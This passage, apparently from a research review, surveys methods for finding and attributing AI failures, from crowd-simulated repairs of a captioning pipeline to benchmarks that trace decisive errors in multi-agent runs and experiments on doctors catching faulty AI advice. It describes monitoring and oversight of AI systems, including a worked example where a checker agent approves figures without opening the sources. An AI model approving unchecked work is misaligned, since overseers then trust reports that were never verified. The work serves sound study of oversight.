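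The workers also simulated near-perfect components, which engineers may be unable to build. The figures show where there is most to gain, but designers still have to judge which gains are achievable. Nushi and colleagues suggest passing on only some of the corrections to simulate a modest improvement, but they did not test this.

Some repairs appeared to make captions worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, 57.1% of captions were satisfactory, 0.7 percentage points less than with no repair. A drop that small in 1,000 photographs could easily be chance. Individual captions are better evidence of harm than the average, because even with the right activity, the language model could produce a phrase such as "A woman holding an office".

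The corrections also showed that most of the detector's mistakes were false detections, and that the reranker often chose sentences containing words with low detector scores. Workers also flagged faulty phrases, many of which recurred in other captions. Filtering out sentences with these phrases would have removed 16% of the top captions in the full collection of 40,504 photographs.

### Pandora: predicting which captions fail

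Simulated repairs help designers decide which component to work on, but users cannot learn from them which photographs the system will handle badly. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) presents Pandora, a set of tools for describing the conditions under which a system fails. The team tested Pandora on the same captioning system and reused the workers' corrections for the same 1,000 photographs.

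Pandora produces two kinds of report. A content view describes when the system fails by relating failures to what is in the photograph. A component view describes how it fails by relating failures to the state of the components, such as the detector's confidence. Designers can build either view from crowd data or system data. In a content view, crowd data are the objects and activities that workers thought worth mentioning, and system data are the words the detector listed. In a component view, crowd data are measures of quality, such as the share of listed objects that workers accepted, and system data are the components' confidence scores.

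Pandora first groups photographs with similar lists of objects, which in this case gave 30 clusters, such as kitchens, trains and baseball. For each cluster it builds a decision tree, a series of simple questions that ends in a prediction of whether the caption will be satisfactory. In the baseball cluster, for example, one question is whether the detector listed a kite. When it did, the caption was usually wrong. A tree tends to leave out features that overlap with one already used, so Pandora also ranks all features by how informative each is about failure.

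The reports showed that the share of satisfactory captions, 57.8% overall, varied widely between clusters. In the ten clusters for which Nushi and colleagues give results from crowd data, it ranged from 46% for pictures of men with phones, ties or hats to 100% for pictures of vegetables. Comparing crowd data with system data also showed that the system captioned real baseball pictures well, but that its detector found baseball in pictures that had none. Captions were satisfactory for 80% of the photographs that workers' labels placed in the baseball cluster, but for only 63% of those that the detector's words placed there.

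The detector listed a cat in 20% of the photographs, although only 3.8% contained one, so at least four out of five of these detections were false. "Cat" ranked second among the content features from system data, which makes the word a useful warning that the detector has probably misidentified what is in the picture.

A person still has to find the reason for any association the tree identifies. In the kitchen cluster, captions often failed when someone in the picture was standing. The researchers looked through these photographs and compared the captions with ones people had written. They concluded that "standing" was too general, and that people preferred captions with a specific activity, such as cooking.

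Nushi and colleagues measured how often the trees correctly predicted whether workers would find a caption satisfactory. Always guessing the more common outcome is right more than half of the time, so the table compares the accuracy of trees built from crowd data with that baseline.

| Photographs | Guessing the more common outcome | Content tree | Component tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with a single tree | 57.8% | 59.7% | 71.1% |
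| Trains | 77.4% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
| Snowboarding | 75.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Men with phones, ties or hats | 54.5% | 67.5% | 84.2% |

A single content tree for all photographs beat the simple guess by only two points. The content tree for trains gained nothing, while the one for snowboarding gained 20 points. Such a gain may come from a handful of pictures, because the 30 clusters average only 33 photographs each.

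Separate trees for each cluster raised the overall accuracy of the content view to 75.6%. Part of this improvement comes from the clustering itself, because knowing the cluster makes the outcome easier to guess. In the ten clusters with published figures, guessing the more common outcome would be right 71% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the content trees and 80% for the component trees. The trees therefore added about ten points in these clusters. Comparing them with the overall rate of 57.8% would exaggerate their contribution.

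With separate trees for each cluster, system data predicted failures at least as well as crowd data, with accuracies of about 78%. The system has these data while it runs, so it could use them to decide when to defer to a person. It would still need people's ratings for training, and those ratings are uncertain, since individual workers agreed with the majority only 84% of the time.

### Searching for confident errors

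Pandora analyzes failures in an existing sample, which may not include rare errors. Deferral also misses these errors if the machine is confident when it makes them. Researchers call such confident errors unknown unknowns, as in Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*.

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid crowd workers to submit web pages that a piece of software would get wrong with high confidence. The software keeps advertisements off pages with hate speech. Checking random pages would find few of its misses, because fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the software is 95% accurate, 20,000 random pages include about 20 with hate speech, of which it misses one. Inspectors would have to read all 20,000 to find that page, and would also come across about 1,000 false alarms.

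The researchers needed several attempts to make this work. At first, workers waited between a few minutes and several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers showed them the software's classification immediately, they submitted mostly harmless pages that the software had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech that it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the software was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error and tied the bonus to the software's confidence. Workers earned up to 50 cents for a page that the software had misclassified with near certainty, and much less for one that it had narrowly misclassified.

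In the final version, the software was wrong on 27% of the pages workers submitted. The usual method, in which people inspect a random sample spread evenly over all confidence levels, found errors in 9% of pages. For a similar program that detects adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were severe, meaning the software was completely confident that the page was harmless.

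These percentages give the share of submitted pages that were errors. The share of all errors that workers caught is unknown, because nobody knew how many remained on the web. The researchers showed that the errors workers found followed patterns. A new model trained on some of them classified others well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. The same model did poorly on errors from the random sample, so the two methods appear to find different kinds of mistakes.

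Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, objected that such a game leaves the search entirely to people. In their method, an algorithm chooses which items to check, and a person only supplies the correct label. Their main example is a cat-and-dog classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Because color alone separates the two groups, the classifier labels a white dog a cat with high confidence.

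The algorithm takes all the pictures that the classifier has confidently called cats and groups those with similar features and similar confidence. It checks one picture from each group, then repeatedly chooses the group with the highest value of

average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

The algorithm receives a reward of 1 for each confident error it finds, minus a penalty for the person's time. It gives a larger bonus to groups it has rarely sampled, so that it doesn't stop sampling them too early. Statisticians call this a bandit method, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. In one test on cats and dogs, the algorithm correctly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs more often than a group of white cats.

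Lakkaraju and colleagues created this blind spot themselves by removing every dog that was not black from the training pictures. The method would do no better than a blind search unless errors were concentrated in certain groups and the available features distinguished those groups. It also searches only a fixed collection, whereas the workers in Beat the Machine could bring in any page on the web.

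Later projects combined the two approaches or opened the search to the public. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law approximate a model's confident predictions with simple rules and challenge crowd workers to produce examples that break those rules. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 contest that rewarded participants for finding photographs that leading image classifiers had mislabeled.

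### Failure reports from users

People who use a system come across its errors without looking for them, and can often say what went wrong. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) examines how developers could use such descriptions. The main test case was software that detects, with more than 99% accuracy, whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. Crowd workers looked at its mistakes and wrote 163 short reports on why they thought it had failed, for instance because the glasses had no rims.

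The researchers also built Deblinder, a program that maps phrases from the reports by meaning. Ten AI practitioners used it to form hypotheses about the software's weaknesses, and they largely agreed. Seven suggested that the software struggled with thin, clear or missing rims, five with dark or tinted lenses, and four with something covering the eyes.

The reports alone cannot confirm such hypotheses, because they describe only failures. The software may fail on clear-rimmed glasses no more often than on others. The reporter may also have picked the wrong cause, for example if everyone in the failed pictures with clear rims also wore their glasses low on the nose. Deblinder therefore lets developers test a hypothesis by collecting new pictures that fit it, or by editing a picture, for example to darken the rims, and checking whether the output changes.

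Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the software with 673 extra pictures, many of which matched the suspected weaknesses. At almost every size of the original training set, this version did better than one retrained with 644 ordinary extra pictures of people with and without glasses, though the advantage shrank as the original set grew. This experiment tested a fix, whereas the captioning studies end with recommendations and do not report what happened when engineers followed them.

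The researchers also collected 55 reports on a different captioning system. Many mentioned frisbees, as the system often described a standing dog as holding one whether or not one was there. Such reports describe failures of the whole system rather than of a component. One practitioner, whose product chained several models together, noted that Deblinder could not show which model was at fault.

### What the designs assume

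All these methods require people to understand the system's inputs and outputs. Anyone can see that a kitchen contains no blender, but the practitioners in the Deblinder study thought that failure reports would generally not work for financial data or signal processing, where a person looking at the input may not notice an error. Reports on X-rays would have to come from radiologists, who cost far more than crowd workers.

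The methods also assume that the people are better at the task than the machine. *Human-AI Symbiosis*, a survey by Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021), places simulated repairs among designs in which the human is the expert. That assumption was safe for captions in 2017, but it is less safe for systems that outperform the people who check them.

Simulated repairs and Pandora's component views also require separable components with readable outputs. The captioning pipeline suited both methods because its detector passed on a list of ordinary words, which a worker could correct. A single large model that turns a photograph directly into a caption has no such list. Content views would still work for that model because they need only the input and a rating of the output. The repair method cannot handle systems in which a later component sends results back to an earlier one.

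The captioning studies show that crowd workers can diagnose one pipeline at modest cost, and that experienced designers can be wrong about which part of their own system is weakest. The studies cannot show how often designers are wrong, or whether the last component is usually the best one to improve. Both used the same system and photographs and many of the same workers' answers, so Pandora's results do not independently confirm the earlier ones. Nushi and colleagues also judged a question-answering system and an email reminder suitable for simulated repairs, but did not test the method on either.

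### Language models that propose explanations

Researchers have since automated more of the diagnosis, beginning with the search for patterns. Slice discovery algorithms group a model's similar errors into "slices", and people then describe what the members of each slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are right. They showed 15 people 40 groups of photographs from object-detection software, then checked each description on new photographs that fitted it.

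Participants were more often right about groups from the two algorithms than about random collections of errors. However, a description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. For example, most of the failed photographs may show snow even though the software handles most snowy photographs well. Participants also often explained the same group differently. Because of these results, Johnson and colleagues warn against judging these tools by how coherent their groups look, a criterion many earlier evaluations used.

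Language models now often write the descriptions of failures. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had one analyze about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 sets of test questions. For each answer, the analyst model set out what a correct solution needed, identified the first major error and labeled it. It then sorted the labels into 17 categories. Logical errors were the most common, followed by failures to include something the question asked for, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think researchers have neglected.

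In some projects, people have little part in the search for failures. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error to ask questions about images that vision-language models get wrong, while another model checks the answers. The program found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model looks for the weaknesses of a small one. The developers gave it a starting list of suspected faults, and over several rounds the process rewrote every item and added kinds of failure missing from the list.

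Researchers still test such tools against answers supplied by people. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes reasons why software misses objects in photographs, and a model that handles both images and text checks them. Experts annotated the failures in the benchmark used for comparison. *CB-SLICE* (2026) raises a more basic concern about explanations that come from a separate model. Because that model has no connection to the internal workings of the one under study, its explanation may be plausible without describing how the error came about.

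In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked machine-written explanations both with people and with new tests. Their system examines failed runs of AI agents. Research on failure attribution in this field tries to identify the component or agent, and the step, that caused a failure. The system collected 1,244 failures and wrote 536 descriptions of recurring errors, such as planning an action without carrying it out. Two annotators judged 30 failures twice, once paired with the assigned description and once with a similar description from another group. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and about 17% of the others.

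ProbeAgent tests whether an explanation of an agent's failure describes an error the agent tends to repeat. If an agent analyzes a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report, ProbeAgent builds new tasks that also require a saved result, perhaps from a database, and runs the same agent on them. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way. Only 20 met their standard for a recurring behavior, which required at least three new tasks and the same error in at least two-thirds of them. In another 26 cases the error recurred less often, in 48 it never recurred, and in 25 there were too few new tasks to judge. An explanation may still be right about the original failure if the error does not recur, but it gives engineers less reason to change the agent. Language models also built the new tasks and judged the results, so the test shares some of the weaknesses of the explanations.

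Automated tools can propose so many patterns that some will look convincing by chance. The same risk applies to Pandora, which compares many words across 30 small clusters. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure for screening proposed patterns. For each property of the test questions, such as length, JANUS compares the model's error rates on questions with and without the property. It then randomly shuffles the property's labels and repeats the comparison to see how large a difference chance can produce. Patterns that stand out from chance must recur on a separate set of questions, with a difference of at least ten percentage points.

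In a test with 160 questions about tables, JANUS confirmed that errors were more common when an answer required a long chain of lookups (65%) than when it did not (7.5%). It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks. In simulations without any real patterns, it reported false ones more often than a standard statistical correction did, so its label shuffling has no clear advantage over older methods.

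The null results on the benchmarks are weak evidence that no differences exist, because the samples were small. In simulations with the same number of questions, 115 to 160, JANUS confirmed a real ten-point difference less than 4% of the time. It became reliable only when the difference reached about 36 to 47 points. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 40% to 50% requires about 385 examples with the property and 385 without, even when testing only one pattern. A language model can propose hundreds of explanations in an afternoon, but confirming one with a moderate effect may take several hundred cases with answers that people trust.

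## Benchmarks and user studies on tracing the failures of AI agents

Researchers have built benchmarks to test explanations of AI agents' failures. Each benchmark is a set of failed runs in which someone has marked the agent and the step responsible. Most of the runs come from multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents with different roles pass messages to one another. An attribution method reads the record of a run and names an agent and a step. Its accuracy is the share of runs in which its answer matches the benchmark's. The scores therefore depend on how the annotators decided which agent and step were responsible, and this differs between benchmarks.

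### The decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes, some of them harmless because another agent corrects them later. Who&When (2025), the benchmark that most later work builds on, looks for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Take a run τ, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were, and let the later steps adapt to the change. Call the new run τₜ. The error at step t is decisive if

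Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the benchmark counts the earliest. The agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

Suppose that a user asks a team of agents for the difference in height between two towers. One tower is 150 meters high and the other 400 feet, or about 122 meters, so the right answer is about 28 meters. The run goes as follows:

1. The planner asks the searcher for both heights in meters and tells the checker to compare them with the sources.
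2. The searcher misreads feet as meters and reports 150 and 400 meters.
3. The calculator subtracts one figure from the other and gets 250.
4. The checker approves the figures without opening the sources.
5. The writer gives the user an answer of 250 meters.

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would produce the right answer, so both steps are decisive. At step 4, a checker that opened the sources would have noticed that the figure was in feet and sent it back. Steps 3 and 5 only passed the error on. Who&When attributes the failure to the searcher because step 2 came first.

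The definition describes an experiment, like the repairs that crowd workers simulated for the captioning system, but annotators usually only imagine the experiment while reading the log. The definition also assumes that a corrected run has a single outcome, although agents can behave differently each time they run.

### From 14% to about 46% on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failures, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents, with runs averaging about nine steps, and 58 from a hand-designed system, with runs averaging about 52. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. In the original tests, the best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

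Later methods have improved on those scores. *AgenTracer* describes an early improvement, a small model trained on failures that its developers produced by replaying runs and inserting faults. The model did better than much larger general models of 2025. In November 2026, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reported 69.6% for the agent and 46.2% for the step on all 184 failures, using Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its method works backward from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and numbers or names that recur in different steps, to select the steps the model should read in detail. The model also receives a brief outline of the whole run and the correct answer to the task.

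*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs between agents to see whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully. In one of its examples, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the answer. Tracing the information to its source would lead back to the program, which was right. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) maps how an error could have spread through a run and estimates which hypothetical repair would have stopped it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested leading models using only a prompt. The table shows how often each approach found the right step.

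| Approach | Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 51.6% | 25.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues (prompt only) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

All of these methods do better than random guessing, which would find the right step about 11% of the time in a short run of average length and 2% of the time in a long one. The last row is the least certain because its percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long runs, in which a single long run changes the score for long runs by 3.6 percentage points.

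On short runs, five combinations of method and model score within about three points of each other. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at tracing failures, and Luo and colleagues did about as well with a light model as with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Something other than the models' ability may therefore be limiting the scores. For example, the records may lack the necessary evidence, or the labels may not be the only right answers.

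### What the record leaves out

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. In the tower example, a reader who sees only the searcher's message cannot tell whether the searcher misread the page or the page was wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 184 failures and concluded that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of them from the outputs alone.

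TraceElephant, a benchmark published in April 2026, records each agent's instructions and inputs, its use of tools, and the design of the system. It contains 220 failures from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team led by an orchestrator; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. When given the full record and the correct answer to the task, an attribution agent that could search the record identified the agent or component responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step responsible in 30.3%.

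Hiding the inputs reduced these figures to 56% and 19%, and also hiding the information about the system's design reduced them to 54% and 17%. The loss was much greater for the step, probably because an agent's role is often a clue to whether it was at fault, while identifying the step requires knowing what information the agent had at the time. This is good evidence that missing inputs matter, because the failures and the labels stayed the same.

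A fuller record also takes longer to read, and the extra text can make attribution worse. When Luo and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash the full text of every step in the Who&When runs, its step accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 46.7% when their method selected and condensed the steps. Systems should still record everything, but whoever looks for the cause needs help finding the relevant parts.

Early errors are especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs of TraceElephant, step accuracy was 52% for decisive errors in the last third of the run and only 8% for those in the first third. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* why the consequences of an error can look worse than the error itself. In one example, a wrong click that looks harmless takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent then spends many steps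 on failed attempts to recover, each of which looks like a mistake. Their method passes part of the suspicion on a later step back to the earlier steps it drew on. Using a small model without access to the correct answers, it found the right step in 35.7% of Captain-Agent runs and 23.2% of Magentic-One runs, though they tested it on only about half of each set.

TraceElephant also includes the systems themselves, so an attribution method can run the experiment in the definition. In a second test by Chen and colleagues, the attribution agent proposed suspect steps, then restarted the system from those points to check what would have happened otherwise. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the agent identified the correct step in about six more of the 220 failures. Agent accuracy hardly changed. The gain is small, perhaps because re-running can only confirm or reject steps that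 the method has already proposed.

### Which mistake gets the blame

TraceElephant also uses a different rule from Who&When, attributing a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. A mistake does not make failure inevitable if a later agent has the job of catching it. If that agent misses the mistake, the failure is attributed to that agent.

The two rules give different answers for the tower example. Under the Who&When rule, the searcher is responsible for the failure because of its misreading at step 2. Under the TraceElephant rule, the run was still recoverable after step 2 because the planner had told the checker to compare the figures with the sources. Failure became inevitable at step 4, so the checker is responsible. Without a checker, the searcher would be responsible under both rules.

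Formally, the TraceElephant rule treats failure as inevitable only when every possible continuation fails. Read literally, this would clear the checker too, because a very alert writer could have spotted the mistake at step 5. The benchmark avoids this by counting a chance of recovery only where an agent was explicitly responsible for checking. The result therefore depends on how the designers assigned the roles. If the planner had not mentioned the sources, the same approval by the checker might not have been a decisive failure.

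*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long runs, uses a third rule, which blames the earliest step that introduced an error nobody repaired. If an instruction already contains the error and the recipient simply follows it, the instruction is at fault. In the tower example, the searcher would still be responsible, but if the planner had told the searcher to treat the figures on the page as meters, the planner would be. Zhang and colleagues also list a benchmark of coding agents that separately marks the decisive error, the point after which runs did not recover in practice, and the first visible sign of trouble, rather than choosing a single point.

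Which rule is more useful depends on what the developer wants to fix. Teaching the searcher to read units prevents this mistake, while making the checker open the sources could also catch other kinds. A method that always named the searcher would be right under only one of the rules, so scores on TraceElephant and Who&When are not directly comparable. If the checker is a person, the choice of rule also determines whether that person is blamed.

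### How far experts agree

Even with a fixed rule, experts often choose different steps. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement before the experts discussed their answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the choice of agent and 0.64 for the choice of step.

Agreement was lower on longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive one. In one run, an agent planning a trip records a nightly hotel price as the price of two nights. Later checks correct a separate mistake in the budget but not the hotel price. Twenty-two computer science students labeled the runs, and 294 runs had more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators named the same role in 66.1% of cases but the same step in only 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, the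 steps they named were more than 20 apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team removed 60 of the 1,200 runs, some because the answer remained ambiguous.

The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested on the full set found the right step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. The second figure may matter more to a developer, who could read about ten steps instead of 156. The method named the right role in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the role most often at fault for each type of task would have been right in 40.3%.

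*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has no single correct attribution. For example, when an agent starts by writing code, one analyst may see a mistake because they think it should have searched the web first, while another considers the choice reasonable. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently judged every step of 289 logs, gave reasons and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases.

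MP-Bench keeps these differences and ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them. If all three experts marked the searcher's step in the tower example and two also marked the checker's, the benchmark would list the first with 100% agreement and the second with 67%. A developer would start with the first but also learn about the second. When In and colleagues asked language models for an attribution several times, the answers covered several of the experts' views and gave similar reasons to theirs. They conclude that models scored low on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks assumed a single right answer, not because the models lacked ability.

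The disagreement among annotators supports part of this argument. If trained people who read the same run choose the same step only 40% of the time, a method that disagrees with the official label may still be right. But asking a model several times gives it more chances to match an annotator's choice, so a fair test has to count the wrong answers as well. Jiang and colleagues did so with 50 runs from telecommunications work, each with one or more marked causes. Even with several answers allowed, their method found on average 36% of the causes in a run, and only about 20% of the steps it named were causes.

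Agreement can be much higher when the question is broader. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines failures on a software engineering benchmark, which may be caused by the agent or by a defect in the task. Human annotators who sorted these failures into categories reached a kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.929. The best automated system, which could run code and tests, reached a kappa of 0.833 with the human labels. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. An organization that only needs to know whether to fix the agent or the task can therefore rely more on automation than one that needs to identify the exact step at fault.

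### Failures with built-in answers

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* describes a benchmark of 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the opening steps of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, so the researchers know which step was decisive.

Inserted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. In tests on Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.9% of runs with inserted errors but only 31.0% of runs that had failed naturally. A single prompt found it in 78.7% and 24.1%, respectively. Length explains part of the gap, because the runs with inserted errors are much shorter. When runs with inserted errors had more than seven agent steps, the method's accuracy was 56.1%.

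Natural failures also contain more mistakes that did not decide the outcome, so finding a mistake is less likely to identify the decisive one. When the method reported that an agent had misused information, that step was the decisive one 59.5% of the time in the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, but only 11.9% of the time in the natural failures of Who&When.

The records of a run can reveal which step was inserted as an error. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, the inserted step was the only one that did not match the orchestrator's own list of instructions. A method could have scored well by looking for the mismatch, so they removed the list before testing. Tests of human overseers that use inserted errors face a similar risk, since people may learn to recognize those errors instead of looking for real ones.

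### Tools that let people test a cause

Developers who debug agents can change a run and see what happens, which most attribution methods cannot do. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five Microsoft developers experienced in building such systems. The developers usually saved all the agents' messages in one text file and read it afterward. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more, and the developers had no easy way to pause the agents or change course.

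Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger to provide this. Before each message, it saves the state of every agent, including any web page the agent has open. A developer who suspects a message can go back to that point, edit the message and let the agents continue from there. In the tower example, the developer could change "400 meters" to "122 meters" at step 2 and see whether the final answer is correct. The person decides which message to suspect and how to correct it, while the machine keeps the records, restores the earlier state and reruns the agents. An overview chart helps the person keep track of the original run and the edited versions.

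In a two-part study, fourteen people first used AGDebugger to find where the agents had gone wrong, then edited messages to steer them to the right answer. The tasks were two web research questions that the agent team consistently got wrong. One was about which two presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart, as in the Braintree example, and the other was about baseball statistics. The agents had exchanged 90 messages on the first question and 71 on the second, with more than 6,000 words in each conversation.

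Participants mainly edited messages to give agents more detailed instructions, simplify the tasks, or change the plan. Being able to go back and edit earlier messages proved important for their debugging. But participants used AGDebugger in both parts, so the study does not show how much it improved their speed or accuracy compared with a plain log. Both questions were also of the same type and difficulty. An edited message repairs only one run, so the developer still has to change the agents themselves to prevent the next failure. Epperson and colleagues describe the link between steering and implementation as an open problem.

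Another open problem is telling whether an edit made a difference. If the agents would have succeeded in 30% of re-runs without any edit, a single success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit worked. The developer would have to run both versions several times and compare the results, which takes time and money when each run involves dozens of messages.

DiLLS, another tool for developers, condenses the log into layered summaries and leaves the diagnosis to the developer, who reads from the overview down to the details. Similarly, a language model gave the annotators of *LongRCA Bench* factual summaries to help them navigate the runs but did not suggest causes. The annotators had to support each label with the original text. This requirement matters because a summary can omit the detail that caused the failure, such as a unit of measurement.

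Luo and colleagues note that they did not test whether their attributions help anyone repair an agent, which would require correcting the named steps and running the tasks again. Zhang and colleagues note that their benchmark covers only completed runs. An error that an expert can identify afterward may not have been recognizable at the time, so accuracy on these benchmarks does not show that a person watching the run could have intervened.

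### Failures nobody reports

All of this work starts with a run that is known to have failed. In benchmarks, correct answers reveal the failure, but in everyday use the first sign may be a complaint. Jiang and colleagues designed their method to start from such a complaint. If a user writes that the value in the configuration is 42 and asks why the agent used 40, the method looks for the step that introduced the 40. It distinguishes this step from steps that only reused the number and from the step that showed it to the user.

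Complaints are a poor guide to how often agents fail. Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that in 79% of failures, users gave no overt sign of a problem. A company that investigates only complaints would miss about four failures in five. The failures it does see are probably not typical, since users can complain only about mistakes they notice. The user in the tower example might well accept 250 meters, and then no one would look for the cause.

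Zheng and colleagues looked for signs of failure inside the models that read the record. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to pick out the decisive step from the internal activity of seven small open models. On the short Who&When runs, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of cases when asked, but a probe of its activity found it in 48%. The researchers conclude that the models hold information that is missing from their answers. The comparison favors the probes, however, because they had learned from labeled examples and the prompted models had not. A probe could have picked up patterns in the labels, such as where in a run decisive errors tend to occur.

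Probes score each step but give no readable explanation. Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this approach is proving workable and that the tools are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. Such monitors do not depend on user complaints. But the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, so developers still have to check the text against what the agent did.

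## Controlled experiments on catching and correcting machine errors

Researchers can test whether people catch a machine's errors while working with it by giving them a machine that fails on cases with known answers and counting the errors they correct.

### A failing classifier of heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a diagnostic tool breaks down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers described the system as 96% accurate but had set its answers by hand, so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none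 of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before the AI can influence them.

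Average accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the second group was before seeing the AI's advice. The second group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks.

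Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, accuracy there equals the catch rate. It was 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who had committed to their own answer first. With two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50%. Cognitive forcing did not help, and people in that group changed some right answers to wrong ones. The evidence that forcing did harm is weak, because the gap of 12.5 percentage points is less than twice its standard error, but the result makes a large benefit unlikely.

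The first block also allows a rough estimate of false overrides. If participants caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block too, their 81% accuracy implies that they wrongly overrode about 16% of its correct answers. By the break-even condition, people with those rates reduce total errors only if the machine is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. In the group that committed to an answer first, confidence in their own initial answers fell earlier than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

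Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the experiment. Participants had almost no other information about the patients, and judging heart sounds is only one part of a diagnosis. The AI's decline was fast and always followed the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The last block combined a complete failure with mismatched sound and pictures, so the design cannot separate their effects. Real malfunctions may be subtler and so harder to notice. The researchers recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor such systems across many patients.

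### Wrong advice and experienced readers

Only 11 of those participants were experienced doctors, and few were heart specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested specialists at their own work, asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. These were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

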